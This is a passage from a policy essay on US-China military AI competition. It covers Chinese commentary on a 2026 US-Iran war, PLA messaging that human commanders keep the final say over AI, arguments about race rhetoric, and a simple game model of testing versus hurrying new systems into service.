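The PLA is also losing experienced leaders. Lim (2026) reports in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that in January Beijing began investigating Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Only Xi and a career discipline inspector remain on the commission that commands the armed forces. Lim thinks China is turning to AI partly in the hope that machines will make up for commanders Xi does not trust. If AI cannot supply the missing skill, China could have excellent algorithms and still make mistakes like those at 73 Easting.

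The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, insists that AI will not replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that gave a human commander the final say over AI. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share with that message rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The counts measure only what the PLA wants others to think it believes, and Lim does not claim more. But they fit badly with the picture of a rival that has abandoned all restraint.

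### What Chinese officers took from American wars

American claims about military payoffs are usually meant for Congress, but foreign officers read them too. The Gulf War made a deep impression in Beijing. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, writes that the war revealed how obsolete China's copies of Soviet weapons had become. The 2003 invasion of Iraq then pushed the PLA toward joint commands, which it set up in 2015 and 2016.

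The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that PLA documents on the war leave out Biddle's point that the gap in skill made the technology so effective. The documents mention the need for better personnel, but their main conclusion is that forces must fight jointly, and they borrow the American idea of a technological "revolution in military affairs".

In early 1993, the PLA changed its strategic guidelines to prepare for high-technology war. GAO did not publish its full corrections to the Pentagon's inflated bombing claims until 1997. The PLA might well have made the same changes even with accurate figures, because coalition forces clearly had better weapons.

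Chinese writers have reached at least three different conclusions about the 2026 war. A PLA Daily commentary from April 23, two weeks after the ceasefire, reached the most enthusiastic one. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) quotes its claims that the campaign had "practically demonstrated and validated" the military value of AI and that rapid change was "inevitable". When the commentary appeared, the United States had published no error rates for its targeting. The commentary also urged the PLA to develop ways of disrupting an opponent's AI-assisted kill chain.

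Ma's commentary shows how a claim can grow abroad. Ma cites nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours and credits Maven and Claude with making that scale possible. Ma then speculates that AI may have helped lure Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, out of his bunker, arguing that AI is good at strategic deception. Readers in Beijing have no way to check this.

Researchers at Chinese military institutes have been more careful. According to Breaking Defense, Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science says years of intelligence work and rehearsal gave the American systems the data they needed, and warns that even powerful algorithms are of little use when their information is outdated. Two of his colleagues, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, drew their lessons from Iran's side and recommended backup command posts and cheap weapons that wear down an enemy's defenses. An army that followed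 their advice would invest in surviving American targeting as well as copying it.

Other Chinese commentators emphasized politics. Zhou (2026), in *8 Takeaways from the US-Iran War*, argues that military strikes cannot solve political problems and that the war left Washington back where it started. The Cipher Brief covers a PLA post that took from the war a warning against "blind faith in peace" and "the logic of superior firepower". *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that the war may make Beijing more confident because Chinese analysts saw the limits of American power.

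China was interested in military AI before the war, and much of the research that Breaking Defense describes is older than the war. Breaking Defense found no proof that the PLA has turned the war's lessons into doctrine or purchases. The American claims probably helped Chinese officers who already wanted more money for AI to argue for it, much as Chinese advances help their counterparts in Washington.

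### Speed against testing

Critics of the race argument say that talk of a race can itself do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning one. They argued that even if nobody is racing, the rhetoric makes governments feel insecure and discourages them from cooperating or debating openly, which makes a real race more likely.

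Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that a shared belief in an AI race is more dangerous for countries than falling behind, because it may lead them all to rush unsafe systems into use. In 2021 he disputed the term "arms race", arguing that military spending on AI was too small a share of defense budgets for the term to apply.

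The point about spending is much weaker now. If they do not overlap, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 requests for AI, joint command and control, and autonomous systems total about 7.5 percent of a $1.5 trillion budget. Congress may grant only a fraction of that money, but the request alone is large enough to alarm a rival.

Scharre's worry about safety has held up better, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that skipping tests does not always save time. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day rule for new models and listed assurance, meaning confidence that a system is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but it assigned no office or money to provide it. Kane and Chaudhry also report that operators learn to distrust a model when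 nobody has mapped how it fails, and then work around it, much as special operators in Somalia did with Maven's first algorithms.

The strongest defense of hurrying comes from the security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's term for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A government cannot see inside its rival's laboratories, and a rival that means no harm today may change its mind. Both problems would remain if people stopped using the word "race", and Chinese officers would still have noticed thousands of strikes on Iran. On this view, a state that is unsure of its rival's strength or intentions may be right to hurry, even if the rival turns out to have been weak.

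Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said much the same about the missile gap. In a 1967 speech he admitted that the United States had built a larger nuclear force than it needed. He blamed a lack of accurate information about Soviet plans, but he did not think the 1961 decision was unjustified, given what his department knew then.

### What a wrong estimate costs

A simple game shows when an exaggerated claim can start a race and what harm an understated one would do. Two rivals each decide whether to test a new system fully or hurry it into service. If one side hurries while the other tests, the side that hurries gains *g* and the side that tests loses *g*. A side that hurries also loses *c* through accidents and wrong targets, whatever the other side does. The table gives the result for one side.

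| | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | −*g* |
| Hurry | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

Hurrying is the better choice in both columns whenever *g* is larger than *c*. Suppose that *c* is 3 and the true gain is only 1. Two well-informed governments would both test, and neither would lose anything. If exaggerated claims convince both that the gain is 10, both hurry and each loses 3. The same happens if the true gain is zero. So a race can start even if no one has gained anything from the technology, and each side can point to the other's haste as evidence that the gains are real.

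Now suppose the true gain is 10 but one government believes it is 1. That government tests while its rival hurries, and so loses 10, more than three times the loss from the needless race. If both governments underestimate the gain, both test and neither loses anything, but neither can count on its rival to make the same mistake.

A government can do better to hurry even if it thinks a bold claim about AI's military payoff is probably false. If it assigns probability *r* to a gain of 10 and otherwise expects a gain of 1, the expected gain is 1 + 9*r*. This exceeds 3, the level above which hurrying is the better choice, once *r* passes two ninths, or about 22 percent.

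The result depends just as much on *c*, the harm from skipping tests. If *c* is 8, the government should hurry only if it is at least 78 percent sure of the large gain. The dangers Aschenbrenner himself fears from superintelligence, which include losing control of it, would make *c* very large. Hegseth's rule that slowness is the greater risk assumes that *g* is larger than *c* for every project, but his memorandum gives no estimate of either.

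The model oversimplifies the choice, since a force can test some parts of a system while it fields others. It also leaves out that governments could learn more before deciding. Suppose that both governments put the probability of the large gain at 30 percent. Both hurry, and each loses 3. If each first ran a trial that revealed the true gain, they would find a small gain 70 percent of the time, and both would then test and lose nothing. Each government's average loss would fall from 3 to 0.9, plus the cost of the trial. Even a government that ran the trial alone would benefit. If it found that the gain was small, it could test and lose 1 while its rival hurried, instead of hurrying too and losing 3.
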